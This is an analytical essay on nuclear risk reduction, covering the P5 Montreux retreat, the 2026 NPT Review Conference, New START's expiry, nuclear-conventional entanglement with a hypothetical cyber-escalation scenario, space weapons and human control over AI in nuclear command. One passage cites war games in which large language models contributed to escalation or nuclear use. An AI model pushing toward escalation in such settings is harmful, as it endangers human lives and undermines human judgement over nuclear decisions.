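Nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states both support strategic dialogue, greater transparency and the NPT. But the nuclear-weapon states talk more about arms control, while the others talk more about cutting stockpiles and deployments.

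The P5 and non-nuclear-weapon states also differ over operational measures. The P5 most often mention de-targeting, which means not aiming missiles at specific enemy targets in peacetime. Under a 1994 US-Russian arrangement, a missile launched by accident would land in the open ocean. Non-nuclear-weapon states more often ask for de-alerting, which makes weapons slower to launch. De-targeting reduces the danger from an accidental launch, but a nuclear power gives up little by agreeing to it because it can quickly restore the targets. De-alerting would give leaders more time in a crisis but would also remove a capability that some of them consider essential.

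Some countries have priorities that hardly came up in Montreux. Latin American and Caribbean states present their nuclear-weapon-free zone as a form of risk reduction. Iran emphasises negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Opatowski counts where proposals appear and does not judge their merits, so a frequently mentioned measure is not necessarily a good or widely accepted one.

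### The objection that it replaces disarmament

Egypt, Iran, South Africa and other states have voiced concern that risk reduction could distract from disarmament or replace it. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that campaigns for disarmament, adds that nuclear risks "cannot simply be managed away" and will last as long as the weapons do.

In their introduction, Baklitskiy and Opatowski call disarmament the ultimate way to deal with nuclear risk, and argue that measures to make nuclear use less likely should accompany disarmament efforts until they succeed. The retreat's participants similarly thought that focusing only on disarmament would miss many practical steps.

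The reply is right that risk reduction and disarmament are compatible. A state can set up a hotline and still dismantle its warheads, and the hotline could save lives in the meantime. But the critics are predicting how governments will behave, and showing that a state could do both does not refute that prediction. The 2026 Review Conference offers better evidence.

### What became of these ideas

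The Montreux participants could build on proposals in the draft document of the 2022 Review Conference, which included a commitment to "making every effort to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again". The conference had failed a year before they met, but Opatowski notes that the passages on risk reduction did not cause the failure. The experts saw the draft as evidence of common ground among the five powers.

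They also wanted Washington and Moscow to keep to the numerical limits of New START, which neither was fully implementing by then. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in over fifty years no agreement limited the two largest arsenals. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to continue observing the central limits informally.

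The expiry of New START also ended a system for sharing information. The American risk reduction centre, which exchanges notices with its counterpart in Moscow, had processed about 24,000 notifications under the treaty. Some older arrangements are separate from New START, including a 1988 agreement that requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. These arrangements can prevent a test from being mistaken for an attack, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

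In New York that spring, the Review Conference failed for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute was over Iran, whose nuclear facilities the United States and Israel had attacked. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on including a sentence that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of the draft's condemnation of the attacks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision.

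The changes to that text bear on the disarmament objection. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts. Negotiators removed references to no first use, a successor to New START and the urgency of disarmament. They expanded the passages on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and other ways of avoiding miscalculation. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

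This is largely what the critics had predicted. It does not prove that risk reduction caused the retreat on disarmament, since the P5 might have resisted those commitments anyway. Other states did defeat an American attempt to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. But the draft suggests that the P5 will accept risk reduction most readily where it leaves their arsenals alone. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also criticises the five but recommends that they work on risk reduction through the P5 process, where dialogue has stalled.

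States at the conference also disagreed over who should negotiate. The United States proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, called the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and said China had no interest in it.

After a meeting of the leaders of China, Russia and the United States, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no basis for resuming dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that he meant both talks between Moscow and Washington and talks that included Beijing. In December, however, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that the three countries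 would discuss the narrower subject of nuclear risk reduction. Britain and France are not part of that group, and a British expert in Montreux had suggested that a common agenda on nuclear risk was more a matter for the other three powers than for all five.

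## Cyber operations, artificial intelligence and space weapons

Hotlines and launch notifications work best when each side can tell a nuclear weapon from a conventional one, and an attack on nuclear forces from an attack on conventional forces. This is difficult because modern militaries' nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, networks and launchers, an overlap specialists call entanglement. An attack on a conventional system can therefore damage a nuclear one, or appear intended to.

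Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, writing for SIPRI (2025), give American and Russian examples of systems with both nuclear and conventional roles. The United States has early-warning satellites that detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and its stealth bombers that can carry nuclear weapons also have a conventional role against ships. Russia's Iskander system launches short-range missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

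### How an intrusion could be misread

The most sensitive overlap is in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In a hypothetical example of the danger, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. B uses a single military network to bring its leaders warnings from satellites and radars and to carry their orders to both conventional and nuclear missile units.

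1. A's hackers break into the network to locate B's conventional missiles and, if ordered, to delay their launch. They have no interest in the nuclear units and may not know that those units use the same network.
2. B's technicians discover the intrusion. They can see that it has reached machines that relay nuclear orders, but they cannot see what A intends. Access that lets an intruder copy messages may also let the intruder block them.
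3. B disconnects part of the network to clean it, so its leaders receive less warning data than usual.
4. The leaders consider the possible explanations. A may be spying, or going after the conventional missiles. But a counterforce strike might also begin with an attempt to blind B and cut its communications, and that is the explanation B can least afford to dismiss wrongly.
5. As a precaution, B moves its mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases. A sees the movement, does not connect it with a limited cyber operation, and suspects that B is preparing to strike.

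This is inadvertent escalation, and a hotline might not stop it. To explain that it was interested only in the conventional missiles, A would have to admit to the operation, and B would expect the same explanation from an enemy planning a disarming strike.

Some intrusions would be more dangerous than this one. The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament's *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025) warns that an attacker could falsify warning signals and make leaders believe that an attack was imminent. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese and American experts have also discussed the possibility of a third party carrying out a cyber operation to provoke a conflict.

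How long a state has to investigate depends on how it keeps its forces. Russia and the United States can launch some missiles within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them longer. China may be giving up some of that time. The United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

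B's suspicion also fits what real governments have said. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace and outer space could lead to "potentially crossing the nuclear threshold".

Baklitskiy's colleagues at UNIDIR published studies on the connection between cyber operations and nuclear weapons in 2021 and 2022, before the Montreux retreat.

### Whether to separate the two kinds of forces

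One way to reduce entanglement is to keep nuclear and conventional forces apart. At the retreat, an American expert proposed that China separate its nuclear and conventional launch sites. British experts said that their own country's nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities overlap in so many places that separating them does not make sense. Baklitskiy and Opatowski report that the British experts held this view even though they associated the risk of accidental use mainly with such overlaps.

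The two positions are compatible because they concern different parts of a nuclear force. Britain has, in a sense, separated its launchers, since all its nuclear weapons are on Trident missiles carried by submarines. The remaining overlaps are probably in communications, bases and the conventional forces that protect the submarines, which are much harder to separate. Separate launch sites would not have helped B, whose problem was a shared network.

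China also has a reason to refuse the American proposal. If nuclear and conventional missiles share a site, an attacker cannot be sure which launchers carry nuclear warheads. A government that fears a disarming strike may value that uncertainty, and separating the missiles would remove it. Beijing would therefore find the proposal easier to accept if Washington also ruled out disarming strikes, which is the other American suggestion.

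### Countries without nuclear weapons

Entanglement also involves countries without nuclear weapons. Baklitskiy and Opatowski write that cyber capabilities, AI and advanced conventional weapons can blur the distinction between nuclear-weapon states and other states. An ally without nuclear weapons might support another state's nuclear mission or be able to threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. They conclude that discussions of nuclear risk involving non-nuclear capabilities should include such countries.

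Ukraine has since shown that the second possibility is real. In 2024 and 2025 its drones, some guided by AI, struck Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerial attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. It also covers aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed state.

Russia did not respond to these strikes with nuclear weapons, so an attack on entangled or even plainly nuclear systems does not automatically lead to nuclear use. But one war is limited evidence. Russia knew who was attacking and had little reason to think that Ukraine could destroy its whole arsenal. It might have interpreted the same strikes differently if the United States had carried them out.

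Su and colleagues suggest that growing doubts about American protection could lead Japan to seek cyber and electronic means of disrupting an adversary's NC3, which China or North Korea might consider escalatory. Neither Ukraine nor Japan belongs to the P5 process, so an agreement among the five would not bind them.

### Three space proposals and concerns

Many NC3 systems depend on satellites for early warning, navigation and secure communications. But the retreat's participants spent little time on space, and the report mentions only three specific issues.

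The first was an American expert's suggestion that China join the commitment not to test direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth and destroy a satellite without first entering orbit. The commitment would be useful because a successful test can leave dangerous debris, but it covers only testing. A state could keep the missiles it already had, and could still jam a satellite or hack the ground station that controls it, so warning satellites would be hardly any safer in a war.

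One expert also proposed banning space-based weapons for attacking targets on land, as a subject on which the five powers' interests might converge. The Outer Space Treaty already forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, so the new ban would mainly affect conventional ones. No state is known to have deployed weapons for attacking land from space, which should make them easier to give up but also means that a ban would not remove any existing danger.

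The remaining issue was American concern about Chinese work on fractional orbital bombardment. Such a system sends a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before completing a full orbit. The warhead can take a less expected route than the usual Arctic one and so avoid some warning radars. Participants suggested that China does not appreciate this concern, and that the United States does not appreciate China's fear of a limited American first strike.

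A Chinese planner could reasonably see the weapon as a way to get a retaliatory strike past American missile defences, while an American planner could reasonably see it as a means of surprise attack. Neither of the other two proposals would clearly cover it, because it does not attack satellites and China could argue that a weapon that passes briefly through orbit is not based in space.

### Artificial intelligence at the retreat

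Participants said even less about AI. They asked whether emerging technology would be a good topic for the P5 or "too ambitious and untimely". Some thought that if the P5 did discuss AI and nuclear weapons, they could build on the concept of responsible use.

American experts raised the problem that arms control discussions about emerging technologies focus more on rules and norms than on verifiable limits. The problem is especially hard with AI. Inspectors can count missile silos, but no government is likely to let a rival examine the software in its warning system. Even if it did, it could change the software after the inspectors left.

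Baklitskiy's published work at UNIDIR discusses AI only in passing. He was listed as a speaker at UNIDIR's *Risk at the intersections*, a two-day event in Geneva in January 2026 on emerging technologies and the effects of nuclear war. The published programme lists him on the closing panel, about managing several kinds of risk together, but does not include the speakers' remarks. Another UNIDIR researcher, Yasmin Afina, was on the panel about AI, cyber and space technologies.

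### Which states have promised human control

Since the retreat, diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has centred on a promise that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's count, which draws on three separate texts, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have made this promise, though their commitments differ in scope.

| State | Position on human control |
|---|---|
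| France, United Kingdom, United States | Undertook in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| China | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 "Blueprint for Action" from an international summit on military AI |
| Russia | No clear official position |
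| India, Israel, North Korea | No clear official position |

The three Western states' wording goes further than the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" that decision should also include the warnings and analysis that reach a president. Russia's position is vaguer. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His statement is reassuring about the present but does not commit Russia to keeping a human in that decision.

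In December 2025 most UN members tried to turn these voluntary statements into a general demand. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, but China did not.

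Three of those governments therefore voted against a principle they had proclaimed in 2022. They may have objected to other parts of the text, which says that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use. They may also prefer to define human control themselves. In either case, the vote suggests that the existing pledges are not a sure basis for a binding agreement.

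Officials from some non-nuclear-weapon states have privately worried that insisting on human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, objections from such states led the United States to leave the principle of human control out of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking wider support.

### What a pledge leaves uncovered

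Even a universal pledge about nuclear decisions would address only part of the problem. SIPRI distinguishes AI in NC3 and in nuclear delivery vehicles, such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone, from military AI with no direct role in nuclear forces. Its analysis concentrates on the last group, which such a pledge would not cover.

A decision-support system is software that organises intelligence, predicts what an opponent will do or recommends a response. A president might make every decision personally and still depend on such software for their entire understanding of the war. Users may not know why the system reached its conclusion, and may accept it without much scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Faster analysis can also create pressure to decide faster.

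Having a human in the Soviet warning system helped in 1983 because Stanislav Petrov doubted the computer. Requiring a person to be present does not ensure that they will have the time, information or confidence to disagree with it.

Some of the evidence about AI's weaknesses is quickly becoming outdated. Su and colleagues cite studies and war games in which large language models contributed to escalation or nuclear use, but those models were much weaker than the ones available at the end of 2026. SIPRI's claim that AI is poor at judging an opponent's intentions draws partly on an article from the winter of 2021–22 and may also be out of date.

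Better models would not remove the concern about human judgement, however, and could make it worse. An officer who has seen a system give the right answer many times has little reason to question the next one. But there have been very few nuclear crises, so a good record in ordinary operations is weak evidence of how the system would perform in one. On the other hand, AI might detect a real attack sooner and give leaders more time to think. Whether they would use that time to check the warning or prepare a quicker response depends on their procedures and how much they trust the system.

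AI could also make conventional weapons better at finding and destroying nuclear forces. For example, it can help analyse images of mobile missile launchers or guide drones when an enemy jams their communications. SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. A government that feared losing its weapons might disperse them, adopt launch on warning or consider using them first. This is a newer form of the fear that Russian experts described in Montreux, and human control over nuclear launch would not relieve it.

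Militaries could train officers to challenge AI recommendations and compare them with independent sources. States could also require more than one person to approve a nuclear strike, but this would be a major change in France, Russia and the United States, where the president alone can make the decision.

Su and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept broad bans on military AI and suggest rules for behaviour instead. Their model is the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which set rules for how ships and aircraft should act near each other. Such rules partly answer the American experts' complaint about verification, because a state can see whether a rival's drones stay away from the bases of its own missile submarines, even if it cannot easily inspect the rival's algorithms.

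### The Stockholm Initiative and the 2026 Review Conference

The Stockholm Initiative had brought many of these concerns into the NPT in April 2025, in a working paper from fourteen states, including Germany, Japan and Sweden. They asked the nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control, report regularly on how they were reducing technological risks, and carry out independent "fail-safe" reviews of the safety and reliability of their nuclear systems. They also saw benefits in the new technologies, such as using AI and satellite images to check compliance with arms control agreements.

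Their most relevant proposal for a case like that of A and B was a commitment not to attack or interfere with another state's NC3. Entanglement makes the scope of this commitment hard to define. A promise covering every network with a nuclear function would let B protect its conventional operations by running them through those networks, while one covering only purely nuclear systems would still allow A's intrusion. States would also have to decide whether spying counts as interference, and they could not easily verify that everyone had stopped. Even so, a narrow promise to leave clearly nuclear systems alone would give governments a reason to keep hackers away from the most dangerous targets.

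The first draft at the 2026 Review Conference took up both ideas, calling for human control over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks from entanglement and from interference in command and control. Several governments said the draft did not deal adequately with AI in NC3, and some asked for an explicit requirement of human control over decisions on nuclear use, according to Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

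The Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among the supporters of some version of the human-control language. Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia called the reference unnecessary and that it disappeared from the text. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that only Russia had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control. The final draft also omitted the passage on entanglement and interference. According to the United Nations, it kept a milder reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, but the conference never adopted the draft.

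Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations, though the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Russia opposed the language in New York. France, Britain and the United States had already accepted the principle in their own words, but their votes at the General Assembly five months earlier show that they also resist having other countries write the commitment for them.
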